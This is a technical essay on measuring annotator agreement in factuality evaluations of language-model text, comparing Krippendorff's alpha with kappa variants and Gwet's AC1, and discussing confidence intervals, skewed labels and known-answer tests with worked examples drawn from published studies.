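With three or more annotators, alpha compares every pair of labels for the same claim. A claim with *m* labels has *m* × (*m* − 1) pairs, counting both orders, and each pair gets a weight of 1 ÷ (*m* − 1). The weights for a claim add up to *m*, so each claim counts in proportion to its number of labels. A claim with only one label is excluded because there is no second label to compare it with.

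| Claim | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Labels counted | Weighted mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | supported | supported | unsupported | 3 | 2 |
| B | supported | supported | missing | 2 | 0 |
| C | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported | 3 | 0 |
| D | missing | supported | missing | 0 | 0 |

Four of the six pairs for claim A are mismatches. Each has a weight of one half, so they add up to 2. The eight labels that count include four of each kind. Observed disagreement is therefore 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, expected disagreement is 2 × 4 × 4 ÷ (8 × 7) = 0.57, and alpha is 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.57 = 0.56.

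Alpha stays accurate on average when labels are missing at random. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated studies with known agreement and then deleted labels. Even with half the labels deleted, alpha stayed within 1% of the true value on average. But if annotators skip the claims they find hard, or researchers treat "unable to decide" as a missing label, the gaps aren't random. The remaining claims are easier, so alpha will probably be too high.

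### How other coefficients treat chance

Most alternatives to alpha start from agreement instead of disagreement:

coefficient = (Aₒ − Aₑ) ÷ (1 − Aₑ)

Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate Aₑ.

To see the difference, suppose one annotator is lenient and calls 70 of 100 claims supported, while the other is strict and calls only 30 supported. They agree on 60 claims, 30 as supported and 30 as unsupported, and only the lenient annotator calls the other 40 supported. The last two columns give the coefficients for the earlier example, where the splits were even, and for this one.

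| Coefficient | What it assumes about chance | Even splits | Lenient and strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | All annotators draw from one shared pool of labels, without replacement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Fleiss's kappa | The same, but with replacement | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator draws labels at random, with that person's own frequencies | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Weighted kappa | The same as Cohen's kappa, with partial credit for labels that are close | 0.80 | 0.31 |
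| Gwet's AC1 | Annotators get easy claims right and guess on hard ones | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Cohen's kappa is higher in the last column because two people with such different habits would agree by chance on only 42% of claims, against about 50% for two people drawing labels from a shared pool. Hayes and Krippendorff object that this lets systematic disagreement inflate kappa. Artstein and Poesio think the coefficients serve different purposes, since Cohen's kappa uses the chance agreement expected between these two annotators and alpha uses the chance agreement expected between any two. Alpha seems more useful for a factuality study, where annotators usually stand in for other people who could do the same job. Reporting how often each annotator chose each label would show the difference in strictness directly.

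Fleiss's kappa works with any number of annotators and is almost identical to alpha for complete nominal labels. The small difference comes from the *n* − 1 in alpha's formula and disappears as the study grows. However, Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels for every claim. When Zapf and colleagues deleted half the labels and excluded every item with a missing label, its estimate was off by more than 20% in all three of their test scenarios. The original weighted kappa, like Cohen's kappa, compares only two annotators.

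AC1 rests on a more specific story about how annotators behave. According to *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model*, it assumes that they always classify easy items correctly and choose between the labels with equal probability on hard ones. That paper considers this more realistic than the assumption behind Cohen's kappa, but argues that Gwet's formula gives a biased estimate. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the formula for expected agreement:

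Aₑ = Σ(*p* × (1 − *p*)) ÷ (*K* − 1)

Here *p* is the share of labels in each category and *K* is the number of categories. The result can't exceed 0.5, so AC1 can be much higher than alpha when nearly all the labels are the same.

Randolph's kappa, the measure used in Bologna and colleagues' study, treats all available labels as equally likely, so its value depends even on labels that nobody uses. In the example with even splits, it would be 0.80 with two labels available, but 0.85 if the instructions also offered a third that neither annotator chose.

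### Putting an interval around alpha

An alpha from 100 claims is an estimate, and another 100 claims from the same models would give a different one. No simple formula describes how alpha varies from sample to sample, so researchers usually estimate the variation with a bootstrap, which treats the claims they have as a stand-in for all the claims they could have drawn:

1. Draw 100 claims at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw. Some claims will appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all the labels for a claim together.
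2. Calculate alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat the first two steps thousands of times.
4. Sort the alphas and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The rest span a 95% interval.

For the example with even splits, the interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.90. With 20 claims and two disagreements, alpha would still be about 0.80, but the interval would widen to roughly 0.5 to 1.

A single claim can change alpha substantially in a small study. In an example from Krippendorff's guide, four observers label 12 items and nominal alpha is 0.74. The observers gave four different labels to one of the items. Hughes (2022) calculated in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* that removing this item would raise alpha to 0.86.

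The bootstrap in Krippendorff (2006), *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha for coding predefined units*, draws pairs of labels instead of whole items and keeps the expected disagreement fixed. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of studies. In Zapf and colleagues' simulations with 100 items, intervals from Krippendorff's method typically contained it only about 60% of the time. Hughes's 2021 paper reports 74% for the same method. Drawing whole items and recalculating both disagreements, as in the steps above, came close to 95% in Zapf and colleagues' tests, especially with 200 items. Hayes and Krippendorff drew pairs to get their interval for the election articles, 0.71 to 0.81, so it is probably too narrow.

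Even the better bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are very few items, because resampling repeats some items, which makes the data look more uniform than they are. Hughes's 2022 paper proposes a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the estimate changes. In simulations with 4 to 16 items, its intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. For the 12-item example, the jackknife interval is 0.23 to 0.95, so the labels are compatible with anything from poor to nearly perfect agreement. A bootstrap that keeps expected disagreement fixed gives 0.46 to 1.00.

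A bootstrap can't measure the uncertainty in alpha when annotators agree on every claim. Every resampled set then has an alpha of 1, so the interval has no width, even if the study covered only ten claims. Resampling claims also doesn't show how much alpha would change with different annotators.

Claims from the same text aren't independent. For example, an annotator who confuses two people with the same name may mislabel a whole biography. Drawing claims individually therefore tends to make the interval too narrow, so it is safer to draw whole texts, with all their claims and labels. For the agreement in Min and colleagues' study, that means drawing from the biographies of about 18 people instead of hundreds of claims.

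## What an alpha value shows and hides

The usual standard for deciding whether labels are good enough to use comes from Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis. It advises researchers to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions from labels with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80.

The 0.80 threshold for alpha began as a practical observation by Krippendorff, who noted in 1980 that correlations between two hand-labelled variables tended to be statistically insignificant when the reliability of the labels was below 0.80. Random labelling mistakes weaken correlations. If only one of the variables contains them, the correlation is multiplied by roughly the square root of alpha. For example, an automatic metric that would have a correlation of 0.60 with perfect labels would have one of 0.54 at an alpha of 0.80, 0.49 at 0.667 and 0.38 at 0.40. The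 correlation falls smoothly as alpha decreases, with no sudden drop at 0.80.

Researchers also describe the same range of values in very different words. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a study of Hindi text written by people and models, says that an alpha of 0.776 for factuality ratings "indicates considerable consistency". *Graph2Counsel* (2026), a study of generated counselling sessions, describes values of about 0.70 as moderate to good. Song and colleagues call 0.578 strong. By Krippendorff's standard, the first two support only tentative conclusions, and 0.578 is too low even for those.

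One objection to a fixed cut-off is that alpha describes the labels of individual annotators, while many studies use an average. If *k* annotators make independent mistakes, the reliability of their average is approximately:

*k* × alpha ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × alpha)

With an alpha of 0.40, the average of three annotators' labels has a reliability of 0.67. A lower alpha is therefore acceptable in a study that averages three labels per claim than in one like Min and colleagues', where a single annotator labelled most of the biographies.

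A cut-off for alpha also doesn't account for the pattern of disagreement. Suppose two models each write 500 claims, 100 of them false. One annotator labels every claim correctly. Another accepts 30 of the second model's false claims because they sound confident, but labels the rest correctly. The annotators agree on 97% of the claims and alpha is 0.90, but the second annotator's labels give the models precisions of 80% and 86%, when the true figure for both is 80%.

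Suppose instead that each annotator mislabels a random tenth of all the claims. Alpha drops to about 0.53. Both models score about 74%, which is too low, but the comparison between them is still correct. The biased case is realistic, since Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive text.

### When nearly every claim is supported

Alpha also depends on how often annotators use each label. In every row of this table, two annotators label 100 claims and agree on 90. The first row is the balanced example from the previous section. The last column gives the share of "unsupported" labels where the other annotator also gave the same claim that label.

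| Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Split | Expected disagreement | Alpha | Rejections shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 80% |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 67% |
| 88 | 2 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 29% |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0% |

In the last row, 95% of the labels are "supported", so two labels drawn at random would differ less than 10% of the time. The annotators rejected ten claims between them but never the same one, so they differed on 10% of the claims. Their agreement is therefore slightly worse than chance.

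This matters more as models make fewer errors. Suppose each annotator rejects 90% of the false claims and 2% of the true ones, and the two annotators' mistakes are independent. Only the model improves from row to row below.

| Claims that are false | Percent agreement | Alpha | Rejected claims that are really false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 0.80 | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.72 | 83% |
| 2% | 96% | 0.42 | 48% |
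| 1% | 96% | 0.27 | 31% |

Percent agreement rises and alpha falls even though the annotators are just as accurate as before. But the fall in alpha reflects a practical problem. When 2% of the claims are false, more than half of the claims an annotator rejects are true, because there are so many true claims to reject by mistake. Such labels are still adequate for estimating the model's precision, which would come out at 96% instead of 98%, but they are poor for finding the model's errors or testing whether a metric can detect them.

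Some systems are already near the bottom of this table. When ChatGPT wrote biographies from retrieved passages in Chiang and Lee's study, annotators using the original method found support for 98.3% of its claims.

### Is a low alpha only an artefact?

Researchers who get a low alpha often blame lopsided labels and argue that the annotators agreed. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, make this argument about a system that answers questions using the Danish National Encyclopedia. Three annotators rated 100 answers from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.50 for relevance and 0.60 for the quality of the retrieved articles, but only 0.01 for faithfulness, where the mean rating was 4.78. Hussain and Nielbo attribute the 0.01 to the narrow range of ratings, and say that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near 0 if almost every answer had the same rating.

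If all three annotators gave 99 answers a 5 and the remaining answer a 4, observed disagreement would be 0 and alpha would be 1. If every rating were a 5, expected disagreement would also be 0, and alpha would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero. According to Krippendorff's guide, alpha is 0 when observers can't distinguish between the items or when they assign values at random.

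Annotators can disagree a good deal even when the mean rating is 4.78. If every rating below 5 was a 4, there were about 66 fours among the 300 ratings. Annotators who agreed perfectly would have given three fours to each of 22 answers. If they had assigned the fours at random, about 40 answers would have one four, 11 would have two, and only one would have three. Alpha would then be about 0, close to what Hussain and Nielbo found. The ratings support their conclusion that the answers were mostly faithful, but the annotators didn't agree on which answers were worse.

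Hussain and Nielbo also point out that the annotators' average faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.59 with an automatic judge's scores. This is surprising because, by the formula above, an average of three ratings with an alpha of 0.01 has a reliability of only 0.03, which should limit its correlation with anything else to about 0.17. Sampling error may explain part of the gap. It may also be that one annotator noticed the problems that lowered the judge's scores, while the other two gave nearly everything a 5.

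The defence is partly right, because alpha is fragile when the ratings span a narrow range. In the example with 99 fives and one four, changing just one of the 300 ratings from a 4 to a 5 would cut alpha from 1 to 0.50, though a single rating is weak evidence about the annotators' reliability.

The defence is stronger in *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), where annotators checked 60 items from a set of ambiguous questions with generated answers. Agreement was 98.9% both on whether the rewritten questions removed the ambiguity and on whether the long answer was consistent with the short ones. Fleiss's kappa, which is almost the same as alpha here, was 0.851 for the first judgement and −0.006 for the second.

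The published figures fit three labels per item, although the study mentions five annotators. On the first question, all three annotators probably rejected the same two items and split on one other. On the second, they probably split on one item and accepted the other 59. Those two rejected items therefore account for the whole difference between a high kappa on the first question and one below 0 on the second.

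Park and colleagues are right that the annotators hardly disagreed on the second question, since only one label in 180 was a "no". But the sample contained almost no bad answers, so we can't tell from these labels whether the annotators would agree on one. The study's main text gives a kappa of 0.95 for what appears to be the same question, and the two figures are hard to reconcile.

The number of rejections helps distinguish these cases. With one rejection in 180 labels, a kappa near 0 means the sample is uninformative. With dozens of reduced ratings, as Hussain and Nielbo probably had, an alpha near 0 means annotators saw faults in different places.

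Switching statistics doesn't solve the problem. *Graph2Counsel* drops alpha for its safety ratings because unsafe sessions are rare, and instead reports the share of sessions on which the annotators agreed. That share would also be high if the annotators had called every session safe without reading any of them.

*Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an index that compares the variation in ratings with the maximum possible, which occurs when half the annotators choose the lowest rating and half the highest. The index is 0.84 overall for several kinds of generated text, and the study concludes that the annotations are reliable. But the index would be about 0.96 for the 66 fours scattered at random, because the difference between 4 and 5 is very small compared with that between 1 and 5. The index measures whether annotators gave similar ratings, which provides little evidence of whether they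 could tell good answers from bad ones.

A better remedy is to have two people label extra texts that are likely to contain errors, such as biographies of obscure people. Researchers should report alpha for those texts separately, because it will usually be higher than alpha for an ordinary sample.

### Claims, texts and systems

The same labels can give a different alpha for sentences, for whole texts and for the systems that wrote them. In *LongDocFACTScore*, Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023) created LongSciVerify, a set of labelled summaries. They had three systems summarize the same 30 research papers, 15 from the PubMed collection and 15 from the ArXiv collection. Three experts per collection judged whether the source supported three randomly chosen sentences from each summary. A summary's score was the average of its three labels.

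| Unit | ArXiv | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence labels | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Summary scores | 0.70 | 0.82 |

By Krippendorff's standard, the ArXiv annotations are too unreliable to use as sentence labels, but the same annotations support tentative conclusions when combined into summary scores. The PubMed annotations support tentative conclusions as sentence labels and are reliable as summary scores.

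Averaging cancels some random disagreements but shrinks real differences between summaries. If faulty sentences were scattered at random, the two effects would roughly balance and alpha would stay about the same. Alpha rises when faulty sentences cluster in particular summaries, as they would if one system were much worse than the others. The higher values therefore don't mean that the experts judged sentences more consistently.

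The experts also had an easier task than someone checking a summary against a whole article. For each sentence, they saw only two snippets of one to three sentences, which a program had selected for their similarity to that sentence. Because all three experts saw the same snippets, they had fewer reasons to disagree.

Bishop and colleagues report an alpha of 0.82 for their own annotators' scores of PubMed summaries and 0.61 for those of Krishna and colleagues' annotators, who could consult the entire article. Bishop and colleagues' use of preselected snippets may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different summaries and annotators. Only Bishop and colleagues had clinicians or final-year clinical students judge the PubMed summaries.

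Alpha for whole systems can be higher still. It was 0.90 in Song and colleagues' study of texts generated from data, partly because the systems differed so much. On ice hockey summaries, for example, the best system averaged 0.22 errors per text and the worst 4.47. Annotators could disagree about many individual errors and still agree about a gap that large. Systems of similar quality would probably produce a much lower alpha.

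The overall figure also combines very different kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Parts of words | Errors per text | System averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |

Annotators agreed fairly well about which systems got facts wrong, but not at all about which ones were misleading. The alpha of 0.90 wouldn't support a claim that one system misled readers less than another.

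Researchers should therefore calculate alpha for the unit their conclusion is about. Ranking systems requires agreement on system averages, while testing whether a metric can identify false claims requires agreement on individual claims, which a high alpha for systems does not establish.

### Estimating alpha for FActScore

Min and colleagues published percent agreement for their biographies but not alpha, which can be roughly estimated from the share of each label. For ChatGPT, leaving out refusals, about 58% of the labels were "supported", 32% "not supported" and 10% "irrelevant". Two labels drawn at random would differ 55% of the time. The annotators disagreed on 10% of claims, so alpha would be about 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82.

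| System | Percent agreement | Estimated alpha, three labels | Estimated alpha, two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 96% | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT | 90% | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Perplexity AI | 88% | 0.73 | 0.52 |

None of these alphas comes from Min and colleagues. The three-label estimates assume that Min and colleagues counted agreement over all three labels, and that the tenth of the sample labeled by two annotators had the same mix of labels as the rest. The last column instead assumes that the agreement figures covered only "supported" and "not supported".

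ChatGPT and Perplexity AI differ by only two percentage points in raw agreement but by about 0.09 in estimated alpha, because Perplexity AI had a more lopsided mix of labels. Each figure is based on biographies of only about 18 people, so part of that difference could be due to chance. Even so, the labels for Perplexity AI, the most accurate of the three systems, are probably the least reliable. With an estimated alpha of 0.73, they would support only tentative conclusions about individual claims.

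### What to report beside alpha

The most useful addition is a table of how often each combination of labels occurred. Suppose two annotators label 1,000 claims from 40 biographies:

| | Second annotator: supported | Second annotator: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: supported | 930 | 8 |
| First annotator: unsupported | 32 | 30 |

Agreement is 96% and alpha is 0.58. The table also shows that the first annotator rejected 62 claims and the second only 38, so the model's precision is 93.8% according to the first and 96.2% according to the second. They shared only 60% of their rejections. A reader can calculate all of these figures from the table's four counts, as well as Cohen's kappa or any other coefficient for two annotators.

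For graded ratings, researchers should also report how large the disagreements were. In *LOOMSUM* (Zhou, You and colleagues, 2026), three annotators rated claims from summaries of financial reports on a five-point scale.

| What annotators judged | All three gave the same rating | All three within one point | Ordinal alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the source supported the numbers | 69.5% | 76.0% | 0.595 |
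| Whether it supported the analysis | 71.9% | 75.4% | 0.479 |
| Whether the summary linked the two correctly | 74.8% | 80.6% | 0.532 |

The numbers had the lowest exact agreement but the highest alpha, so the choice of statistic changes which judgement looks most reliable. The first two columns also show how far apart the annotators were, which alpha alone would not. Allowing a difference of one point adds only four to seven percentage points to agreement, so most disagreements were of two points or more, and the annotators often reached quite different conclusions.

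Zhou and colleagues calculated these figures from the original ratings, before the annotators discussed their largest disagreements. This is the right order, because agreement after a discussion doesn't show how closely annotators would agree working separately.

A study should also state:

- The unit and the distance, for example nominal alpha for claims or interval alpha for each text's score.
- A 95% interval, calculated by resampling whole texts if each contains several claims.
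- How many texts and claims had more than one annotator, and how the researchers chose them. Alpha from an easy tenth of the sample may not apply to the rest.
- Separate results for each system and kind of error, with the number of rejections in each. An overall alpha can hide one system whose errors annotators can't agree on.
- Whether percent agreement counts pairs of annotators or requires everyone to agree. If three annotators choose between two labels and are unanimous on 82% of claims, pairs of them agree 88% of the time.
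- What evidence the annotators saw, and whether each had to find it independently.

Releasing the raw labels, with a code for each annotator and text, would let readers check most of these points themselves.

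## Whether annotators who agree are right

Suppose two annotators check the claim that Ilse Varga studied in Vienna, and both find a newspaper obituary that wrongly says she did. Both mark the claim as supported, so they agree on the wrong answer.

Suppose a model writes 100 claims, 20 of them false. Two annotators label every true claim correctly and reject the same ten false claims, but both accept the other ten, which repeat a common misconception. Agreement is 100% and alpha is 1, yet the annotators have missed half the errors and estimated precision at 90% instead of 80%.

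Disagreement between annotators sets a minimum on their error rate. If two annotators choose between two labels and differ on 10% of claims, one of them must be wrong about each of those claims, so their average error rate is at least 5%. It could be much higher, because both could be wrong about any claim on which they agree.

A second annotator's opinion may not be independent. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot in which people checked long research reports. Second annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first annotator or made the same superficial judgement, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

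### Items, people and lapses

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate the causes of labelling mistakes. Their formula describes how inclined an annotator is to choose the correct label:

*Y* = *μ* + *β* + *ρ* + *σ*

The higher *Y* is, the more likely the label is to be correct. The term *μ* is the item's true value, and the other three are sources of error.

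| Source of error | Example | Would a second annotator expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The item (*β*) | "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression", which people might call false or unverifiable | Not if both make the same mistake |
| The person (*ρ*) | Someone without medical knowledge keeps rejecting the true claim that vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures | Yes, if the second annotator has that knowledge |
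| The occasion (*σ*) | Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is gets it wrong once, when tired | Usually, since two people rarely lapse on the same claim |

Adding annotators averages out occasional lapses, and also lasting differences between people if the annotators have different backgrounds. It does little to correct errors on items that mislead nearly everyone.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to 500 items, each labelled by the same four annotators. The annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another, which is similar to judging faithfulness. Measured against the consensus label, a typical label had about an 18% chance of being wrong. The chance rose to 32% for an item one standard deviation harder than average, and to 23% for an annotator one standard deviation less reliable than average. These figures are rough because there were only four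 annotators, but they suggest that errors depended more on the item than on the annotator.

The analysis treats the consensus as the correct answer, so if all four annotators make the same mistake, it counts four correct labels. Chew and colleagues warn that people may agree because they use the same shortcut, such as accepting a sentence that shares many words with the source. The framework describes shared errors, but measuring them requires an answer established independently of the consensus.

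Asking annotators to review their own work can catch lapses, but it doesn't solve this, because people tend to stand by an interpretation they still hold. When the four annotators judged their earlier labels and explanations again two months later, they were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones.

### Confident wording

Annotators can also make the same mistake because of how a text is written. Crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues overlooked factual errors that the researchers caught, especially when the answers were assertive.

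Crowdworkers reported factual errors in more of the cautious answers than of the answers written without instructions about tone. The researchers found the opposite, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer factual statements. Anyone relying on the crowdworkers' labels would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate, when it probably made them more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that their own labels may be biased too, but they checked the answers more carefully than the crowdworkers did.

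The usual quality checks would not have revealed the problem. In a related experiment by the same team, crowdworkers' agreement on factuality was 0.64 by Gwet's AC1, which the researchers considered good. As an attention check, the experiment included some answers written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these answers lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were reading the text. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of an answer seems to have affected their judgement of its facts.

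### How known-answer claims work

Organisers can test annotators' accuracy directly by hiding claims with known labels among the others and counting how many each annotator labels correctly. Two annotators who both accept a false claim are both marked wrong, even though they agree. Dreyer and colleagues used such a test to exclude unreliable workers, and Krishna and colleagues used planted errors to choose whom to hire.

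The results can also correct a factuality score. Suppose annotators reject a share *s* of the known false claims and a share *f* of the known true ones. If they reject a share *r* of the ordinary claims, then:

estimated share of false claims = (*r* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For example, if annotators reject 15% of ordinary claims, 60% of known false claims and 5% of known true claims, then about 18% of the ordinary claims are false. The model's precision is therefore about 82%, although annotators accepted 85% of its claims.

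This correction assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Annotators will look better than they are if the planted errors are too obvious, and worse if they are too subtle. The test also needs enough true claims to show how often annotators wrongly reject them.

### Specialists checking research reports

Huang and colleagues used claims with known answers to test expert annotators, who were PhD students with publications in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health or engineering management. Each student wrote six research questions in their own field, and three AI research systems produced reports on them. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set contains 15 reports, which implies that there were only five experts.

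The researchers selected about 40 claims per report, favouring claims that were important or that an automatic checker had doubted. Of the 621 claims in the test set, 143 had known answers. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of these, based on mistakes that research systems really make:

- In a sentence about antibiotic resistance, they swapped two papers, so that each got credit for the other's finding.
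- They changed a resistance gene's frequency from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.
- A study had found that persistence was among the factors associated with better listening scores in language learners. The altered claim made it the primary factor.

The other 23 were true, narrow claims with a cited source, which a language model and then a person had checked. The experts knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

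In the first round, experts labelled every claim themselves. In each of the next three rounds, an automatic checker assessed the claims and gave evidence wherever its verdict differed from the existing label. The experts then decided whether the case for the checker's verdict was stronger than the case for the label. They didn't know how good each checker was, and the researchers told them that both the checkers and their own labels were sometimes wrong.

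| Round | Checker | Accuracy on known-answer claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

Building the whole collection took more than 400 expert-hours, including in-house work on a separate set of computer science reports. The three rounds of objections took only about a third of the expert time spent on the test set, because there was less to dispute each time.

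When the researchers later revealed the known-answer claims, the experts accepted 99.3% of the answers. Accepting an explained answer is easier than finding it independently, but the high acceptance rate suggests that few of the answers were wrong.

### What the 60.8% measures

Planted errors made up 84% of the known-answer claims, so the experts' accuracy of 60.8% can't show that specialists are wrong about four in ten claims in their own field. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" would have scored 84%, more than the experts scored in either the initial round or the first round of objections.

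The experts made 56 mistakes in the initial round. At most 23 of these were rejections of true claims, so the experts accepted between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. That is a high rate for specialists who knew they were being tested. It is good evidence that experts overlook subtle errors, but not a reliable estimate of how often they are wrong about ordinary claims.

Ordinary claims were more often true. Of the test claims that weren't planted errors, 27% had a final label of "unsupported". If all 56 mistakes were missed planted errors, and real errors are equally hard to find, the experts would have been right about 87% of these claims. Their accuracy would be lower if they had also rejected some true claims. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims would have settled the question, but Huang and colleagues don't report them.

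Planted errors may also be easier or harder to detect than real ones. In two of the three published examples, the altered sentence is printed without the web link that followed the original. A missing link could make an error harder to check, or make an alert reader suspicious.

Huang and colleagues call the experts "unassisted" in the initial round, but in the appendix they say only that the experts worked "independently" and don't list which tools were allowed. The experts presumably searched the web, since the researchers had asked for questions that online sources could answer, but it's unclear whether they could also use a chatbot. The safest reading of "unassisted" is that they worked without the study's own checkers.

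They also had limited time. Even if all 400 hours had gone into the test set, the initial round would have taken only about 25 minutes per claim. Huang and colleagues say that a difficult claim can take hours. The 60.8% is what these five specialists achieved in the time they spent, not the best a specialist could do.

### Did the checkers' evidence help?

Huang and colleagues reported who corrected or misled whom in the first round of objections. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of claims.

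| Expert at first | Checker | Expert afterwards | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The checker corrected 32 mistakes and introduced four. It disagreed with the experts about 63 claims, and the experts ended up right about 51 (81%). They would have been right about only 40 if they had always deferred to the checker, so they clearly did not just defer to it.

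It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the checker's evidence, because no comparison group looked at the claims again without seeing it. The experts looked at many claims several times and became more familiar with the reports. Even without evidence, an objection also directs their attention to a claim that is more likely to be wrong.

The table doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The experts had little reason to reconsider the 16 claims that both expert and checker got wrong, because the checker had no reason to object to them. The fact that none of these claims was corrected is therefore only weak evidence that a second look alone achieves nothing.

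*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of more subjective labels, shows how to make the missing comparison. Some annotators saw labels suggested by a language model, while a control group labelled the same quotations without suggestions. A study of research reports could show one group of experts the checker's evidence and tell another only which claims were in dispute. I expect the evidence to matter, because it can lead an expert to a paper they had missed, but the size of its effect is unknown.

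### How the automatic checkers compared

Huang and colleagues also used the final labels to compare automatic checkers. For this test, they combined "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". All the checkers in the table used GPT-4.1 except where noted.

| Checker | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
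| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | Not given |

The first four checkers compare claims with short extracts from search results or similar evidence. About 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that accepted every claim would have done slightly better than any of these four checkers. They often rejected true claims because no single extract contained all the evidence. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but a third of all the claims it accepted were unsupported. DeepFact-Eval reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about details, which helps it distinguish a source that supports a claim from one that only discusses the same subject.

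DeepFact-Eval scored 14.7 percentage points higher than GPT-Researcher, with a 95% interval of 7.4 to 23.3 from resampling whole reports. However, the comparison favours DeepFact-Eval because two versions of it had helped to shape the labels. When an expert accepted its evidence, its verdict became the label it was scored against. Of the other checkers, only SmolAgents had the same opportunity, and only in one round. Separate results for the known-answer claims would allow a fairer comparison. The underlying models are also old by late 2026, so the scores are more informative about the methods than about what current checkers can do.

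### Auditing labels that already exist

Researchers can also look for shared mistakes by re-examining old labels. This is expensive, so they usually let models choose which labels to check.

In the re-examination described earlier, Seo and colleagues inspected only some of the labels that conflicted with a language model's verdict. Three automated reviews first assessed the model's reasoning, which left 344 of the 1,749 items with a plausible case against the label. Two of the researchers then read each of these cases.

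| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 |
| The item was ambiguous | 159 |
| The model was wrong | 68 |

The original label was clearly right in only a fifth of the flagged cases. The two reviewers at first agreed on 52.4% of these cases, then re-examined many of their disagreements to separate simple mistakes from real ambiguity. In one ambiguous case, the evidence supported the claim only if the reader knew that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Seo and colleagues found that 16% of all the items in their sample were faulty or ambiguous, but they warn against applying this rate to the original test sets because they had already filtered and rebalanced the sample.

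Most of the changes were to items labelled "unsupported". The sample began with almost equal numbers of the two labels and ended with 897 supported items and 693 unsupported ones. The annotators in these test sets had often been too strict, whereas the experts in Huang and colleagues' study were too lenient with planted errors, so a single correction for "human error" would not suit both groups.

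Huang and colleagues carried out similar audits when DeepFact-Eval disagreed with labels in three other test sets.

| Test set | Disagreements | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 29 of 188 | The evidence provided didn't justify the label in 12 cases. In the other 17, experts chose the label six times and the checker four times, and couldn't decide seven times. |
| ExpertQA | 90 of 200 | 14 sentences were not checkable. Experts relabelled 30 of the others without seeing either verdict, and matched the checker 28 times. |
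| Factcheck-Bench | 36 of 200 | The researchers considered 32 labels wrong, ambiguous or otherwise doubtful. |

In SciFact, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer was labeled "true". The study cited as evidence found no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it reported a possible link for a rare mutation. The label was based on too broad a reading of the evidence.

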